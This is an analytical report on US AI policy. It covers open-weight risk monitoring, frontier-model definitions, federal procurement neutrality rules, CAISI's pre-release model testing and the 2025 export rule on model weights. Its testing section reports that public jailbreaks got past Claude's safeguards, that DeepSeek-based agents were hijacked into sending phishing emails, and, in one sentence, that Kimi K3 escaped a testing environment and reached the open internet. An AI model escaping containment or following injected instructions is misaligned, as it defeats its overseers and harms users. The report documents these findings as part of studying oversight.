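NTIA's test was marginal risk, which Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains as the specific risk of making weights available, as distinct from the general risks of AI. NIST uses the same term more broadly, to compare a world with the model to a world without it.

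Publishing the weights of a model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if closed chatbots write them just as readily. Suppose instead that open and closed models can both help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, but the closed model's developer blocks most such requests and bans users who persist. Publishing the open model's weights then adds a good deal of risk, because neither protection holds once the weights are public.

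NTIA had to set this risk against the benefits of open weights, which include cheaper access for small companies and more opportunity for independent research. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, according to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. The monitoring would have three parts:

- Collecting evidence. The government would support research into safety and future capabilities, and encourage standards. FedScoop quotes a passage in which NTIA also contemplated "compelling audits, disclosures, and transparency" where appropriate, including for closed models. NTIA was only making recommendations, so compulsory audits would have needed some other legal power.
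- Evaluating it. Officials would track the lag between the appearance of a capability in leading closed models and its appearance in open ones. They would also develop benchmarks and definitions, and keep enough experts in government to interpret the results.
- Acting on it. If the evidence called for it, the government could restrict access to models or reduce the risk in other ways.

The most concrete indicator in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which reproduces NTIA's recommendations, is how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. A one-year lag gives officials about a year to see how people misuse the closed models and to prepare defenses, while a two-month lag removes most of that time.

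Measuring the lag between closed and open models makes sense when a release is irreversible, because it gives the government a chance to act before dangerous weights are public. But the lag will differ by capability, and a short one matters less in essay writing than in finding software flaws. The government would also get no warning from this indicator if the first model with a dangerous ability were itself open.

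NTIA's recommendations do not specify a benchmark score, a level of compute or a lag between closed and open models at which restrictions should begin. NTIA left the benchmarks and definitions for the government to develop later. That was defensible in 2024, when there was little evidence, but it meant open-weight developers could not know in advance which model might lead to a change of policy.

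### The frontier as a benchmark position

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-25, defines a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance". Performance is measured by widely accepted public benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that developers can use to compare their models, or by similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities.

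This definition depends on a model's standing relative to others. The model does not have to be dangerous, and its training compute is irrelevant. Consider two hypothetical models in late 2024:

- One used 2 × 10^26 operations but performs poorly. The interim rule in Biden's 2023 order would have covered it, but it is not a frontier model under NSM-25.
- The other used 5 × 10^24 operations, thanks to an efficient design, and scores close to the best models on the market. It is a frontier model under NSM-25, and the interim rule would have missed it.

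Under a benchmark definition, old models stop qualifying as better ones appear, even though they are no less able to help an attacker than before.

The definition does not say how close a model must be to the best one to count as "near" it, or which tests to use. If the best model scores 90 percent on a test and another scores 84, the second may or may not qualify, and a different test may reverse their order. Once all the leading models score close to 100 percent, the test can no longer separate them. Biden told the AI Safety Institute to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning, but he did not tie the definition to those benchmarks.

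The vagueness of "frontier model" did little harm, because no company's legal duties depended on the term. Biden used it mainly to tell agencies which models to test, with the developers' consent. The institute was to seek such tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, and it could choose two that were widely regarded as leading.

NSM-25 also kept the older term "dual-use foundation model," directing the institute to contact the developer when an agency found that such a model could seriously harm public safety. The two terms make sense together if officials use benchmark scores to choose which models to test and the tests to identify which are dangerous.

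NSM-25 is no longer in force. It survived the revocation of the 2023 order, from which it had borrowed many of its definitions, but on June 5, 2026, Trump signed its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase most likely means the rules for agencies' own use of AI that followed from NSM-25. It might also cover the NIST guidelines, since NSM-25 had asked for guidance of that kind.

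The replacement mentions "the most advanced frontier models" but does not define them, although it defines 11 other terms, including "steerability" and "chain of command". It mainly covers buying and using AI. Trump told the defense and intelligence agencies to make the best models available to their staff without delay, and to update their purchasing procedures within 120 days so they could quickly bring in models from several vendors.

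NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These terms apply to companies that sell to the security agencies, regardless of how their models rank on benchmarks. NSPM-11 does not use the category of covered frontier models from the order Trump signed three days earlier.

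### Neutrality requirements for language models

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

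Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as writing that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". His executive order therefore works through federal purchasing. A developer may sell a biased model to anyone else, but it risks losing federal customers.

On December 11, 2025, OMB's director issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which sets out how agencies should apply the principles (Vought, 2025). It covers any large language model that an agency procures, regardless of how the agency plans to use it. The memorandum uses the order's definition of a large language model, "a generative AI model trained on vast, diverse datasets" that can produce natural-language responses to users' prompts.

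This definition covers models by type, regardless of capability. It applies equally to an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about park opening hours and to the most capable model on the market. It does not apply to frontier models that no agency buys.

The requirements do not apply to contractors that use a chatbot for their own paperwork or to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow them for those systems where practicable. Agencies that use a model under a free, open-source license only have to check it themselves. OMB asks agencies to apply the guidance to image and voice generators where practicable.

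Every request for bids on a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks, safeguards and benchmark scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

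Large developers already publish most of this material for their ordinary customers, so the minimum adds little work for them. An agency may ask for more if it plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public:

| Subject | What the agency may ask for |
| --- | --- |
| Training and instructions | Steps that affect factual accuracy, the hidden instructions that shape answers, filters on content, and red-teaming for bias |
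| Foreign influence | Any development outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules |
| Test results | The vendor's own tests for bias, its methods, and scores for honesty and accuracy |
| Customer controls | Tools for adjusting instructions, comparing models or making a model cite its sources |
| Changes by a reseller | Any extra filters, instructions or fine-tuning that the reseller has added |

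Vought told agencies to avoid, where possible, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, and to focus any extra requests on matters directly relevant to the two principles. An agency may learn something about a model's dangers from its model card, but M-26-04 gives it little basis for demanding the results of tests for biological weapons risks.

Agencies enforce the relevant requirements through their contracts. They should make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend one. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

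Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms. An agency can meet the minimum by collecting the vendor's documents, without testing the model. Many agencies also buy through resellers, which can pass on only what the developer is willing to share.

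The neutrality principle is also hard to enforce because it forbids only intentional bias, and an agency that sees a slanted answer cannot easily tell whether the developer intended the slant. A vendor could argue that it complied by publishing the instructions that produce the slant, since users can then see the judgment behind the answer.

### GSA's draft contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, proposed a standard contract clause in March 2026. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general. It used the Advancing American AI Act's definition of an AI system and defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. After contractors reacted strongly, GSA postponed the clause to a later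 contract update and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

GSA published a narrower version on June 17. It covers contracts in which a large language model processes government data, again regardless of the model's capability. It would cover a small model that summarizes agency records but not a far more capable image generator.

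According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA dropped a broad license that would have let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The agency also added protection for trade secrets and a chance for contractors to fix problems before the government terminates a contract for cause.

The clause would reach further down the supply chain than M-26-04. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that contractors would have to pass its requirements on to companies that have no direct contract with the government. If a small software firm sold an agency a records tool built on a frontier model, the model's developer would also have to accept the data rules, or the firm might have to find another model. The clause was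 still a proposal on July 20 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

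## Government testing of models before release

The NIST unit that drafted the guidelines on misuse also tests frontier models, often before release. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has always relied on American developers to share their unreleased models, and they have always been free to release a model regardless of the test results.

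### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a few days after the president signed Executive Order 14110. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI's tasks changed less than his tone suggested. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and help companies develop voluntary standards. It would also look for backdoors, which are hidden means of access, and other weaknesses in foreign models.

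The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 expanded CAISI's work on foreign AI. CAISI must assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the risk of foreign influence through AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The plan also told CAISI to study whether leading Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate" (quoted in Khanna, 2026), which lets officials decide what to release. The plan is a policy document, so it directs government staff and gives CAISI no power over developers.

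The unit's latest name follows from President Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still describes the unit as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, now on "commercial SI systems".

### What a testing agreement contains

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024. Each is a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements provide for access to "major new models" before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work closely with the UK AI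 Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their memoranda, so five companies had similar arrangements.

Developers supply the models for testing, often in versions that the public never gets. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that companies frequently provide models with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure abilities that refusals would hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's 2025 description of CAISI's role mentioned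 only unclassified evaluations.

NIST has not said in its announcements what the government may publish, or whether a developer can object. In the two joint tests of 2024, the American and British institutes gave their findings to the developer before the model's release and published a summary afterwards, four weeks later for one model and 13 days later for the other. The British institute kept its biological results out of both summaries. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and it has published only a small share of those evaluations.

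NIST's announcements also mention no power to delay or block a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no AI company or federal official is legally required to listen to CAISI. The developer gets a free expert examination and some goodwill in Washington, and still decides whether and when to release the model.

### How a model becomes eligible

In practice, CAISI can test any unreleased model it chooses if the developer agrees to share it. No compute, capability or revenue threshold determines which models it examines.

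The phrase "major new models" gives some guidance, but NIST did not define it when it announced the agreements. The institute's first published test was of an upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that kept the same name, so the parties evidently did not limit testing to models with a new version number. A developer could presumably decide that a later upgrade was too small to mention to the institute.

Testing models only with the developer's consent avoids most of the difficulties with the dual-use definition in Biden's 2023 order, because nobody has to estimate training compute or prove that a model is dangerous before testing it. But a developer with no agreement can release an equally capable model without any government test. Meta, for example, does not appear in either the 2024 or the 2026 announcement.

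CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, but usually only after the weights are public, when a bad result can no longer prevent their release.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5. They used three main methods:

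- Question answering. The model answered questions on a subject such as biology. Usually another model graded the answers, and a person who knew the correct ones checked the grading.
- Agent tasks. The model worked as an agent, meaning that it could use software tools and take many steps by itself, until it finished the task or ran out of steps.
- Expert probing. A scientist watched the model work and looked for strengths and weaknesses that a score would miss.

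Government testers also tried to get around Claude's safeguards with prompts known as "jailbreaks". Experts from the National Security Agency and three other agencies helped with the American tests of o1.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compares o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude. In the table, "best other" is the highest score among the comparison models.

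| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" cybersecurity challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

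On the machine-learning test, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the best improvement humans achieved. The other rows give the share of tasks the model completed.

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. On the American cybersecurity test, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. With only 40 challenges, chance alone could move a score of around one third by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Results also differed between the American and British tests. Claude was slightly behind on the American cybersecurity challenges and ahead on the British ones, while the reverse was true of o1.

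The scores are also hard to compare over time. All four comparison models in the December report had appeared in the November report, but the best score among them fell from 57 to 49 percent on the machine-learning test and rose from 36 to 46 percent on the British cybersecurity challenges. The institutes may have changed their agent software or the number of attempts, or not run every model on every test. A government that wanted to base a legal threshold on such scores would first have to standardize the testing procedure.

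The o1 test was also limited because the version OpenAI supplied often failed when using tools or formatting its answers. The testers worked around these faults, but they warned that a better version might score higher and made no claims about any other version, which would include the one OpenAI released. Early access generally has this limitation, because the model may still be changing while the government tests it.

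The clearest result was that publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most cases the American testers tried. The British testers also got past the safeguards routinely. Anthropic received these findings before release and released the model anyway. This was not necessarily reckless, since both institutes noted that other models had the same weakness and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, and Claude's cybersecurity scores were modest. But the findings could affect the release only if Anthropic chose to act on them.

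### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

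In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, these hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

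Lutnick claimed the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's tests covered only one Chinese company, so they do not support a claim that broad. The 8 percent figure also comes from a single jailbreaking technique, so it does not show that American safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

CAISI found that censorship in the next Chinese model it evaluated, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, varied with the user's language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

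NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, of May 2026, is more detailed about method. CAISI ran the open weights on its own choice of cloud-based chips and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then used nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
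| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
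| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall rating | All five | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall rating with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The probability that model i solves task j is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving the task. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4, which multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

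CAISI concluded from these ratings that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek reported results level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The estimates differ partly because CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests. CAISI included two that were not public, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, so a developer could not easily have trained its model on the answers. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance. Both are good reasons to prefer its estimate to DeepSeek's.

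The eight-month figure depends heavily on how CAISI combined the results. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight. If those weights apply to the nine benchmarks in the table, the single tests of abstract reasoning and cybersecurity each count as much as all three mathematics tests together. DeepSeek did badly on both single tests and nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, so the average lag is a poor measure of any particular danger. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks, and outsiders cannot check the PortBench result because CAISI built that test and has not released it.

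In September 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35 percent less to use than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance. It later published a finding that was awkward for American companies. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American rival on price, on five of the seven benchmarks in the cost comparison.

The July 2026 test of another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was faster and narrower. CAISI and UK AISI published it a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tasks:

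- ExploitBench. The model received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and had to build working attacks on them. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
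- The Last Ones. This is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, against 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The average understates the importance of the single success because an attacker can try repeatedly. CAISI and UK AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks without human help once someone had directed it to and given it initial access. They cautioned that the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalize the attacker for setting off alarms, and contains a path that its designers intended the attacker to find. The estimate of the model's overall cyber ability also rests on ExploitBench alone.

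A capability test of this kind also gives little evidence of what an agent will do when nobody has asked it to attack anything. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from another testing environment in August and reached the open internet. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher interviewed in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), makes a related criticism of agent tests in general, saying that a test that only checks whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

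### Budget, leadership and the halt in publication

CAISI has very little money for this work. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer estimates about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI still has almost six times that budget and more than three times CAISI's staff. This gap may already be affecting results. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credit UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

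The center also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting director since then, and the center still had no permanent director in November.

In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the new executive order on covered frontier models. The White House also had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources. Some officials saw the halt as part of a contest over who would evaluate models, since the order gave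 a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued to test models internally.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and classified results cannot be published. Those concerns would justify leaving out particular details, as the British institute did with its biological findings in 2024, but they are a poor reason to withhold general scores or findings on censorship.

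The halt was partial, since the Kimi K3 results came out in July. Some gaps in publication also began before June. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 in May left out censorship results, which CAISI had published for earlier Chinese models, and Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the omission. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the center tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce's leaders hesitated. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

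### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the details of the arrangement are uncertain.

Critics fear that political appointees will change or suppress findings inconvenient to the president or to AI companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, also argues that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Supporters reply that an obscure office inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, and that closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money.

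The argument about influence has some support. In June 2026, the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Transformer reports that CAISI had only a marginal role in those decisions. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the Anthropic model could do, and his staff apparently tested it, but people closer to the president made the decisions. A center with regular access to the White House might at least get officials to read its results before they decide.

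The promise of money is less convincing, because Congress sets the center's regular budget. Transformer reports that in June a House spending ceiling stopped members from adding more than $20 million for CAISI to a bill, and the center's place in the executive branch would not change that.

CAISI had little independence to lose. While it still answered to NIST and the Commerce Department, the White House removed Burns and officials halted publication. The new arrangement makes such intervention easier, but ending publication probably does more harm. When CAISI published its method and scores, readers could see that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American rival, despite what Lutnick had said about American dominance. Without those reports, nobody outside the government can tell whether an official has softened a result.

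## The January 2025 export rule on model weights

A January 2025 export rule would have given the AI Safety Institute's technical judgments some legal effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, with quotas for countries outside a group of close allies.

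BIS could act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. The rule took effect on January 13, a week before President Biden left office, and companies had until May 15 to comply.

### How a company would classify its weights

The control on models is a single entry, numbered 4E091, in the Commerce Department's list of items that need an export license. A company would have had to answer three questions about its model:

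1. Did training take 10^26 operations or more? BIS kept the figure from Biden's 2023 order, but it counted pre-training and all later training together, even if the developer did them in separate runs.
2. Are the weights unpublished? 4E091 does not cover weights that anyone can download, however capable the model is.
3. Did training take at least as many operations as it would take to match the best open-weight model? If not, the company needs no license.

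If the answer to all three is yes, 4E091 covers the weights.

BIS also wanted to stop developers from using a large model to write training data for a smaller one that stays under the threshold. If more than 10 percent of the smaller model's training operations use unpublished data from a single model, the developer must add the operations that generated the data to the smaller model's total. If the weights of the model that wrote the data are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations that trained it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of them use text written by its own closed model, which took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The total is at least 1.3 × 10^26, so the smaller model passes the threshold.

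### The moving threshold

The third question compares the number of operations used to train the closed model with a threshold, T. T is the number of operations the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best published one, with capability measured by the combined result on widely used benchmarks. A closed model is covered only if its training used at least 10^26 operations and at least T.

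BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 in January 2025, so at first the fixed number would presumably have applied in every case. Suppose T is 6 × 10^25 at that point and two companies have closed models. Another developer then publishes a much stronger model, which raises T to 2 × 10^26.

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the release (T = 6 × 10^25) | After the release (T = 2 × 10^26) |
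| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1.5 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| Model B | 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |

Model A is no longer controlled, although neither its weights nor the text of the rule has changed. If researchers later publish a method that halves the compute needed, T stays at 2 × 10^26, because BIS specified that algorithmic improvements should not lower it. Otherwise, Model A could come back under control after its developer had already exported the weights worldwide.

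BIS reasoned that nobody has an incentive to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download. It also expected powerful models to keep appearing outside the United States, which would make controls on anything behind the frontier ineffective. The open model's developer can be from any country, so a Chinese company could raise the American threshold by publishing its weights. This is consistent with BIS's reasoning, because someone who might otherwise steal a closed model could use the Chinese one instead.

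T measures compute, but closed developers often get more capability from the same amount because of their proprietary methods, as BIS acknowledged. Model A might therefore be better than the new open model, and well worth stealing, when the control stops covering it. Conversely, a badly designed closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations would stay covered even if it were worse than the open one. A combined benchmark score could also hide a particular danger, such as unusual skill at breaking into networks.

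A company could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they published any. Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify the model. The rule gives no value for T.

### Fine-tuned open models

A company that downloads an open-weight model, trains it further and keeps the result to itself has a closed model. To avoid discouraging this, BIS excluded such models from the control unless the additional training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of T, whichever is higher. (The first figure is from the regulatory text. BIS's explanation of the rule gives 2 × 10^25.) The National Law Review reads the percentage as a share of the operations used to train the best open model, but the regulatory text refers to the number needed to match it.

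The percentage only matters once T is above 10^26. If T is 1.6 × 10^26, a company can add up to 4 × 10^25 operations. If the open model itself took 1.6 × 10^26, adding 3 × 10^25 would leave the new model outside the control, but adding 5 × 10^25 would bring it in. Adding 5 × 10^25 operations to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would also exceed the allowance, but the new model would still be below the basic threshold because its total would be about 8.8 × 10^25.

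### Who needed a license

The license requirement applied to every destination, but an exception removed it for many recipients. The exception depended mainly on where the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The eligible places were the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

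Eligible companies could also keep weights in other countries, except in Macau and a group of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China and Russia.

| Recipient of the weights | Where it would keep them | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French company | France | No license, if the site is secure |
| American company | Its own data center in Brazil | No license, if the site is secure |
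| Brazilian company | Brazil | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| London subsidiary of a Brazilian company | United Kingdom | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| American company | Its own data center in China | License needed; no exception |

The requirement also applied to models trained abroad on chips covered by U.S. export controls. A French developer with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a U.S. license to send the weights to a Polish customer.

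BIS also let companies from the eligible places share weights with foreign staff without a license, as long as the staff were permanent regular employees. An American developer could therefore let an Indian engineer in California work with its weights. Customers abroad could also keep using the models over the internet, because BIS did not try to control access to models, rather than just their weights, until its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

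### Security conditions

Companies that used the exception had to keep the weights in a facility that met three sets of conditions by January 15, 2026. As worded, the regulation applied these conditions in Paris as well as in Brazil.

- Buildings and systems. The data center had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the government's security program for cloud services, and an independent assessor had to certify this every year. Rooms with servers could have no windows, and the site needed round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
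- Access to weights. The weights had to be on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data. The operator also had to limit how fast information could leave through each interface.
- Staff. The operator had to vet anyone who could enter without an escort, and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. It also needed a program for detecting insider threats.

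The limit on interfaces was fairly strict. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow function such as answering queries. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it in six months requires a transfer rate of only about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

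### The case for the rule

BIS's main argument was about theft. A thief who has the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and can copy the weights and send them anywhere instantly. A single theft could therefore give a terrorist group permanent use of the model. BIS concluded that it had to examine every application closely, so it adopted the presumption of denial.

The argument about the consequences of theft is strong, but BIS had less evidence of how likely exports were to lead to theft. It cited reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. Those reports show that Chinese companies look for ways around export controls, but weights are a different kind of target from chips, and BIS itself judged that developers held the weights of their best models closely.

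The other argument was that a rule limited to weights made in the United States would do little if a company could rent American chips abroad and train an equally capable model there. BIS therefore covered foreign-made weights and restricted who could train covered models on exported chips. It also warned cloud providers about customers owned by companies from outside the eligible places. A provider training a covered model for such a customer was to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one.

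BIS also expected the rule to make the newest weights spread in stages, which would give officials and developers time to study each generation's dangers and prepare safeguards before the weights were widely available. This aim is more modest than permanent secrecy, and it fits the moving threshold well.

### The case against it

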